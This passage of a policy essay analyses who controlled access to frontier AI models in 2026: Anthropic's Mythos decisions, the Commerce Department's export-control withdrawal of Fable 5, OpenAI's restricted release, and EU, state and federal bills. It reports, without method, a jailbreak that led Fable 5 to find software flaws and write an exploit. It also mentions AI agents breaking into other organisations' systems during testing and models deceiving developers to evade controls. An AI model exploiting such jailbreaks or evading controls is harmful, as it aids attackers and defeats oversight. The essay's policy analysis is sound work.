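Schneier and Lie objected that Anthropic alone had decided whose systems got protected first. They would widen access to people who know neglected fields, such as specialists in medical devices, engineers who run industrial control systems, and researchers who work in less prominent languages. One of their readers replied that professors would share the model with their graduate students. The outsiders could find flaws that large software companies would miss, but every additional user is another way for the model to escape. As a compromise, specialists could use Mythos on Anthropic's premises or send in code for the company to test, so that they got its findings without holding an account.

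Anthropic's defenders can answer that somebody had to choose quickly. No public body had a list of critical software ready or the authority to allocate access. The most obvious public candidate was the US government, which was then trying to end Anthropic's business with federal agencies. A government list drawn up that April might have been no fairer than the company's. But Congress could have questioned officials who left out a hospital supplier, while Anthropic's staff faced no questions that they had to answer. A written rule for choosing partners, with a way for those left out to apply, would have been a very small burden on the company.

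Anthropic briefed senior officials from several agencies about Mythos before it gave the model to anyone outside the company, and later gave government partners access too. On 17 April Amodei met White House officials to discuss working together. Around the same time, the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. Lin cited these dealings as another reason to doubt that the government feared sabotage by Anthropic. Just Security concluded from them that a government that declines to regulate the strongest AI companies still needs them, and so ends up depending on a company it is fighting.

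By 17 April, OpenAI had announced that it would also withhold GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, from the general public. Its decision is weak evidence that the danger was real, because OpenAI also had a commercial reason to show that its model was just as formidable. Two companies now controlled access to this kind of tool, each by its own rules. A supplier that one of them turned down could try the other, but so could an unreliable applicant.

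### The four questions in each case

| | Military limits on Claude | Access to Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Who could see the evidence? | The Pentagon tested each model, but Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used it | Anthropic, its testers and partners; the public got selected results |
| Who could demand reasons? | Judges, from the government | Nobody |
| Who could stop the decision? | Either side could decline the contract, but Anthropic couldn't halt a forbidden use | At first, only Anthropic |
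| Who could penalise afterwards? | The government penalised Anthropic, and a judge undid part of it | Nobody in particular, apart from customers and the press |

The military dispute produced far more scrutiny, but the judges focused on whether officials had followed the law when they punished Anthropic. They did not have to decide whether Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, or whether the ban on domestic surveillance was too broad or too narrow. Amodei explained his reasons to the Pentagon in detail, but the Pentagon was not neutral, because it was a customer negotiating for fewer limits. After two lawsuits and hundreds of pages of evidence, no independent body had ruled on Anthropic's judgment about the limits.

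Mythos was subject to even less outside oversight, since no American agency could demand an explanation and the European Union's enforcement powers over such models did not begin until August. This gap in oversight closed abruptly in June, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

### What can be learned from one company

These decisions do show that an AI company will sometimes give up money. Anthropic turned down its own government, at a cost it estimates in the billions, and kept its best model off general sale while rivals were close to matching it.

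These two cases can't show how often companies behave this way. Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If that is true, several companies agreed to the same request, and because they agreed, no lawsuit made their emails public. Anthropic is also unusual. It argued in court that giving up the two limits would erode its founding purpose, and a company founded for another purpose would not have that reason to refuse.

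In both cases, Anthropic wanted to do less than it could. It would be more dangerous if a company wanted to release a model that well-informed outsiders thought it shouldn't, and neither decision shows how Anthropic would respond to those objections. The independence that let it refuse the Pentagon might even make it harder to persuade, since it would also let Anthropic ignore a safety regulator that could only give advice.

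The government's reactions are a poor guide to which limits were justified. Within seven weeks, it labelled Anthropic a threat for restricting the military's use of Claude and sent officials to discuss working together on Claude Mythos, which the company was withholding from almost everyone else. The restrictions on military use obstructed the government, while the limits on Mythos gave it early access to something valuable.

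## A case of government control: the US review of frontier models in 2026

For a few weeks in 2026, US officials decided who could use some of the world's most capable AI models. In June the government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed offline for 18 days. Two weeks after that order, OpenAI limited the release of a new model because officials asked it to. Congress had passed no law requiring companies to get approval for an AI model, and President Trump had just signed an order that disclaimed any such requirement.

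### A review that companies could decline

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to produce a classified test of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as covered. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, then work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

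Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A later clause says that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a company couldn't sue officials for breaking the order.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, not from its public release, as press reports often suggested. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a model could in principle never reach the public.

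IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days. Trump called off a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he disliked that version and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China (PBS's *Trump signs executive order*). The 30-day period is much easier to justify economically. In the invented example of a company's release, waiting costs about $0.6 billion instead of $1.7 billion, and the review would pay for itself if it cut the chance of disaster by 0.06 percentage points. This assumes 30 days is long enough to find a serious problem.

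The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Schneier and Lie feared that Anthropic would overlook institutions like these when it chose its partners for Mythos.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners. American and British government testers helped examine Fable's safeguards before the launch.

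Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes the main terms. Anthropic needed a licence to send either model abroad or to give any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and violating it could bring criminal and civil penalties.

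Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the Americans whom the letter did not cover. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

### The evidence of danger

Lutnick's letter did not explain the threat. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards.

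The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

The government's version comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account. Sacks says the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He says officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

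Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. After two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested, even its own small model Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit. Anthropic was arguing from marginal risk, that Fable had added nothing to what attackers could already do.

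Anthropic ran this comparison itself and wanted its product back on sale. But it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report can repeat the test, whereas Sacks's description contains nothing an outsider could check. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of Lutnick's department, tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

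The officials may have had a broader worry that this comparison doesn't address. Fable's filters keep the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5. If one narrow trick gets past them, somebody may find a trick that unlocks everything, and Anthropic itself expects that people will eventually find such "universal" jailbreaks. It responded that it relies on several layers of defence, including monitoring that should catch an attacker who gets through the first. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a frontier model.

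That is a good objection to the standard Lutnick seemed to apply, but it leaves open how serious a jailbreak would have to be. There was no agreed answer in June. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first criterion.

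To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also interrupts programmers' harmless requests more often. If the technique was as trivial as Anthropic says, its customers now have a worse product for very little benefit. If Sacks is right, the government got the company to fix a dangerous fault it had been willing to leave in place.

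### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. With such a letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, can privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement starts at once, without the public notice and comment that new regulations usually need. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

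The letter to Anthropic rested on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the bureau to require a licence if an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

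For the letter to be lawful, Commerce needed to win several separate arguments:

1. The models are something the export rules cover. A model's weights probably count as controlled technology, but the letter named the models themselves. In May 2025 the Trump administration had also rescinded the Biden-era rule that put weights on the control list.
2. There was a risk of military intelligence use. Mayer Brown thinks Fable's reported hacking ability gives this some factual basis. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the letter applied to every foreigner, so it treated a Canadian accountant like a Russian spy.
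3. Commerce followed the right procedure. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the department had gone through the consultation and public notice that another part of section 4817 requires, in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published.
4. Letting somebody use a model counts as exporting it.

Lawyers have argued most about the last of these. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule may well cover a foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the weights. But when a customer in Paris sends a request and gets an answer, the weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls or rents. The bureau said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January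 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Commerce could reply that customers can extract some of a model's technology by distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this possibility probably shouldn't make access to a model a controlled release. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

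Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If attack software is such an item, an answer that explains how to build it might be an export. This argument supports blocking dangerous answers, but it justifies cutting off every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters don't work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did. Rozenshtein still considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the one behind the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Harvard essay calls the theory "a considerable stretch".

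The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, asked a federal court to cancel the order. Legion filed on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never have to decide whether using a model is an export. The answer hardly mattered to the company that received the letter, because it had to either obey within hours or risk prosecution while it waited for a judge.

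### Terms of the release

The government restored access in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to a new letter, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls on both models.

Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The company got its models back, but Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if the company breaks these commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

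### OpenAI's turn

Around the same time, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the offices intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI released it on 26 June to about 20 companies, each of which the government had approved.

OpenAI obeyed with some reluctance. It said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this sort of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. OpenAI had judged that the model was below the Critical level for hacking in its own safety framework, and thought the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). On 8 July, twelve days after the limited launch,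 the administration cleared the model for broad release.

This episode counts against the theory that officials were only pursuing a grudge against Anthropic, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the government and still had to wait. The theory had some basis, since the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials were driven more by a wish to hurt a company they disliked than by fear of its model. Officials also treated OpenAI more mildly, asking it to delay a launch, while they forced Anthropic to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

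### Did the government create a licence?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* argued on 26 June 2026 that the voluntary programme was really an involuntary approval system, and that events had confirmed this. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion. It accepted that no single step amounted to licensing, but argued that after the government had shut down Anthropic's models, no other developer could treat an official request as optional.

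This is de facto licensing, in which companies need consent in practice although no law requires it. The argument is persuasive about GPT-5.6, but fear of an order like the one against Anthropic can't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before that order. OpenAI also said that it expected the limited launch to be the quickest route to a broad one.

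It is less clear that a general requirement exists. Two interventions within a month, both over models with strong hacking skills, could be an improvised response to an emergency. To tell this from a licensing system, an outsider would need to know which later models officials reviewed, what they asked for and whether any developer went ahead without their agreement. The government has not published the framework that might clarify these points.

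### The administration's case

The government could act quickly. According to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, Fable 5 was offline within 24 hours of the complaint. The FAA, by contrast, left the 737 MAX flying for months after its first crash. If Amazon had found a really dangerous jailbreak, a process that began with a public consultation would have been too slow to help.

Officials may also know things that a developer doesn't, such as which foreign agencies are trying to break into which American systems. That is a reason for them to take part in the decision and to keep some of the evidence secret. A published hacking test would also be less useful, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on it.

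The White House also argues that it has avoided heavy regulation. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, called the order "a common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP. In this view, the government sees dangerous models early without gaining a formal power to approve them, which later administrations might abuse. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* finds a different merit in the order. It says a government test that can measure when a model has become dangerous is exactly what a compulsory system would need, even though the order rules out such a system.

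The events of June weaken the argument from restraint. If the Commerce Department can shut down a model with a private letter, the government already has much of the power that a licensing law would give it, but without the deadlines and appeals that such a law would normally include. The need for speed can excuse a letter sent without reasons on a Friday evening, but it is a weaker excuse for giving no reasons in the 18 days that followed.

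The government's early access to Fable 5 did not prevent any of this. Government testers took part in thousands of hours of work on the safeguards before the launch, but Amazon found the technique, and officials learned of it only after the model was on sale. Either the testers missed something serious, or they judged such techniques tolerable and more senior officials disagreed. In the second case, the government's own staff had not agreed on a standard.

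### The framework nobody can read

The administration finished its voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the administration would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Later that month, the administration showed the framework to selected technology companies, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

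On 9 September, 28 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), sent Trump a letter asking him to publish it. The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued to enforce a Freedom of Information Act request. The government soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In early November, a White House office declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the nonprofit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

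Protecting classified tests doesn't require this much secrecy. Officials could hide the test questions and a model's results and still publish who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can challenge it.

Keeping the rules secret gives an advantage to the companies that have read them. Those companies can design a model's safeguards to satisfy the reviewers, while a small developer may not know whether its model qualifies for review. Just Security's essay on the executive order points out that the order tells agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions nobody else. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed their approach. But if the largest companies have captured this process, they have gained little from it so far. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales, OpenAI had to delay a launch, and both said they wanted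 a different system.

Favouritism could also affect who gets early access. The Center for American Progress, a strong opponent of the administration, imagines officials giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withholding it from the Democrats. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but without a published definition or list of trusted partners, nobody outside could find out if it did.

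### Compared with a company deciding alone

| | Anthropic alone (Mythos, April) | Government review (from June) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the evidence? | Anthropic and those it invites | Officials too, if the developer takes part |
| Who can demand reasons? | Nobody | Officials can question developers, but outsiders have struggled to question officials |
| Who can stop a release? | Anthropic | The developer, or officials through export controls and requests |
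| Who can penalise afterwards? | Customers and the press | Officials can penalise developers, and voters can remove the president |

The government's involvement made the developers more accountable. Anthropic had to explain its safeguards to people who could reject the explanation, and it changed its product as a result. Nothing comparable happened with Mythos in April.

The officials were much less accountable. The House members asked Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability and who would decide when to restore access. These were the right questions, but a letter from four members can't compel an answer. A congressional committee could have issued a subpoena. Customers who lost the model had no part in the process, although Legion could at least sue. By Pettit's test, the government had become a second doorkeeper with as much discretion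 as the first.

Requiring approval from both the developer and a government reviewer makes the release of a dangerous model less likely. If each errs 10% of the time, independently, both will approve a dangerous model 1% of the time, but at least one will block a good model 19% of the time. The gain in safety will be smaller if the reviewers depend on the developer. Anthropic has promised government evaluators technical staff, testing tools and a large amount of computing power. This support will help them run more tests but may also lead them to share the company's blind spots.

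In the statement announcing the withdrawal, Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein likewise concludes that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set the standards and the procedure.

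## What laws and bills let a public authority see, demand and stop

By December 2026 Congress had not set the standards and procedure that Rozenshtein asked for, though several members had drafted some. The European Union, California and New York already had frontier-model laws, which mostly make developers publish, report and explain. Fewer laws and bills let anyone stop a model, and they differ on who should hold that power and how early it should apply.

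### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add smaller models with comparable capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. Officials can therefore hear about a model before its training ends.

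Article 55 of the Act requires the developer to test such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that offers one way to comply. Under the code, they send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and, before a release, a report on the model. Just Security points out that neither the Act nor the guidance specifies how much a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction.

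These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, then evaluate the model, using outside experts and source code if necessary. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts.

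Companies don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, and they don't have to wait for it to finish a review. The Commission can stop a model mainly by taking it off the European market.

It is unclear how far the Act applies before a model is released. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model that is not yet on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the testing in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, exempts purely internal use only if it isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect people's rights. Use is hard to describe as purely internal when the model gets into another company's servers. A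 court could reconcile these passages by applying the development duty only to models that a company goes on to sell, which would leave out the models it never releases.

The Commission may soon have to take a position. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

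### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and puts most of its duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on the model before or at each release, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

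Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, so a model that hacked another company without hurting anyone might not qualify. It would qualify if it had also deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

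SB 53 also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job includes assessing or managing such risks. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The hypothetical company described earlier, which would make $2 billion in its first year, would make $1 million in less than five hours.

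Two months before SB 53 passed, Senator Scott Wiener's office described its approach as "trust, but verify" in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The enacted law relies more on trust, because it doesn't require an outside audit. But it makes a company's own promises legally binding, so the company can be punished for breaking them. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI disputed this and said the wording was ambiguous. A company can benefit from writing its own rules vaguely, and SB 53 also lets it loosen them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

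Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendment followed in March 2026, which Just Security gives as the date of the signing. The law takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment removed that ban and brought the law close to California's, but New York still gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies, and it sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

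Neither state can halt a release. California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to evaluate their models for safety and build in a way to shut them down. Critics objected that the amount of computing is a poor proxy for danger and that the shutdown rule would discourage open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53 dropped the shutdown rule but kept a threshold based on computing, so a developer that learns to train more efficiently can build a more dangerous model without crossing the threshold.

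### Models from abroad

China does have a power to refuse, through the filing rules and security assessments that Loesel described. But those rules don't cover internal deployment, because they don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

No national law can recall model weights published abroad. A government can fine the developer if the developer does business in the country, order local websites to remove the weights, and forbid local companies to use them. These measures would mostly stop law-abiding users, since an attacker who has already downloaded the model can ignore them.

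Just Security therefore proposes that governments act before training, by controlling the supply of advanced chips. Only a few firms make the chips or the equipment to produce them, including Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and Samsung. A government could license large training runs, or require a risk assessment before a developer uses the most powerful computers. This would give a few allied countries some influence over developers elsewhere. Just Security accepts that this influence wouldn't last, because technology eventually spreads beyond such controls. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of a leading model in January 2025, more than two years after the United States began restricting chip sales to China.

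### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, which went to House committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a revised version in November. The July version sets out each step of an emergency order.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a company's duties grow with its size. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in recent spending on AI must hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government. The verifier can see unredacted records at any time. It applies the cost-benefit standard, judging whether the company has reduced risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic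 risk. A well-funded laboratory with almost no revenue would not have to hire a verifier, however dangerous its model.

If the verifier finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The secretary may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The secretary can renew it only after a new finding. Each order must give reasons and state what the company has to do to end it. The company can ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to a federal court in Washington.

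Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and they were offline for 18 days, so the bill's 45-day limit would not have brought them back sooner. But the bill would have required Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain the danger in writing and, unless the threat was too urgent, to give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. For this type of risk, the bill counts a model's help with a weapon only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". Anthropic complained that rival models could discover the same flaws, and under the bill it could also have used that finding as a legal defence.

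Under the bill, a company could go ahead with a release that poses an unacceptable risk, as long as the danger isn't imminent. In the earlier example, a release with a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster left society $3 billion worse off, so it would fail the verifier's test. But the sponsors' summary includes no provision that blocks a release for failing the test, and the secretary can use the emergency power only if the danger is present or impending.

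Penalties reach $1 million per violation per day for most breaches and $10 million for defying an emergency order. The example company makes about $5.5 million a day, so it could pay the smaller fine for a single violation and still profit, but not the larger one.

### Licences, inspectors and a ban

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison of the bills for the newsletter Transformer. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would use licensed verifiers to test models. A model would stay off the market until the regulator agreed to its release, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it goes on sale unless the secretary makes a case against it. Requiring approval is safer if the regulator is slow or short of staff, but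 it also lets officials block a good model by doing nothing, so a licensing law needs a firm deadline much more than an emergency power does.

Staff may also have been using a model for months before a regulator approves its release. In April, Just Security counted the regulator's late involvement as an advantage because it does not interfere with training and testing. That argument looks weaker since the summer's incidents, which happened during testing. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups asked Senate leaders for independent examination before both internal and external deployment. The Brennan Center's *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) likewise calls for safeguards for risky uses "behind closed doors".

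The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting that demand. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline on 19 November and later a discussion draft. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against outsiders. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and "due process" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

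The SAFE AI Act also deals with AI that builds better AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or how much computing and other resources go into them, and to keep people meaningfully in charge. In practice, it could forbid fully automated AI research. The main weakness is the timetable. The secretary would get the emergency power to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months, so the secretary could use that power in the meantime, probably without the standards meant to guide the decision.

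The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would leave far less to officials. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress would make the main decision once, in advance, so a company could not bargain with a regulator over each model. But how much the bill banned would depend on the list of traits. Reason magazine argues that it would criminalise AI that people already use. If so, it would prohibit a great deal of harmless work.

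Other proposals were less developed. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, House members announced a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate draft in September would let the federal government block unsafe models and would place a duty of care on AI companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

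That Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The Great American AI Act, a June draft, would have blocked state rules on model development for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. FRONTIER's July version would have barred states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, and its sponsors named the California and New York laws as targets. By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. If one passed in that form, states could still go further, so a weak federal regulator would do less damage.

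Any of these bills that haven't passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

### What Anthropic wants Congress to pass

In October Anthropic circulated its own bill, which would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). After the draft leaked, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law.

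Dario Amodei's November plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* goes further. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices, and the government could block risky training. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The plan would therefore cover training and internal use as well as release. Amodei opposes a general pause.

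David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford compliance staff that a new company can't, and it would know the rules better than anyone else, having helped to design them. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which adds to the suspicion because an industry's leaders rarely agree on rules that hurt them all.

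Sacks fears strict rules that keep competitors out, but Hashim criticised the October draft for weak rules that would leave Anthropic free. Both are forms of capture, and it matters which one a bill contains. A rule that applies only to companies spending billions does little to keep out a start-up. A compulsory wait most hurts the company with the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. The capture argument would be more convincing against a licence that every small developer needed, or a standard that only Anthropic's methods could meet. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a good reason for someone else to write the details, but it doesn't show that the plan is bad.

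### Who would hold each power

| Law or bill | See the evidence | Demand reasons | Stop the decision | Penalise afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission, including the model itself | Commission | Commission, mainly once a model is on the market | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | Public gets frameworks; the state gets incident reports and risk summaries | Attorney general, in a lawsuit | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation |
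| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus a new state office | Mostly the new office | Nobody | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's filing rules | Regulators, for public services | Regulators | Regulators, before a public launch | Regulators |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed verifier, at any time | Verifier and Commerce | Commerce secretary, if the risk is imminent | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an order |
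| MONITOR Act | Licensed verifiers | New Commerce regulator | The regulator, by refusing approval | Presumably Commerce or the courts |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce | Commerce secretary, including before internal use | Civil penalties and liability to outsiders |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Presumably a new department | Presumably the same department | Congress, in advance | Criminal courts, on Reason's reading |

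The existing American laws don't give any public authority the power to stop what an AI company is doing, but every federal bill in the table would. All the bills except the ban would give that power to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time.

### Constitutional limits on approval before release

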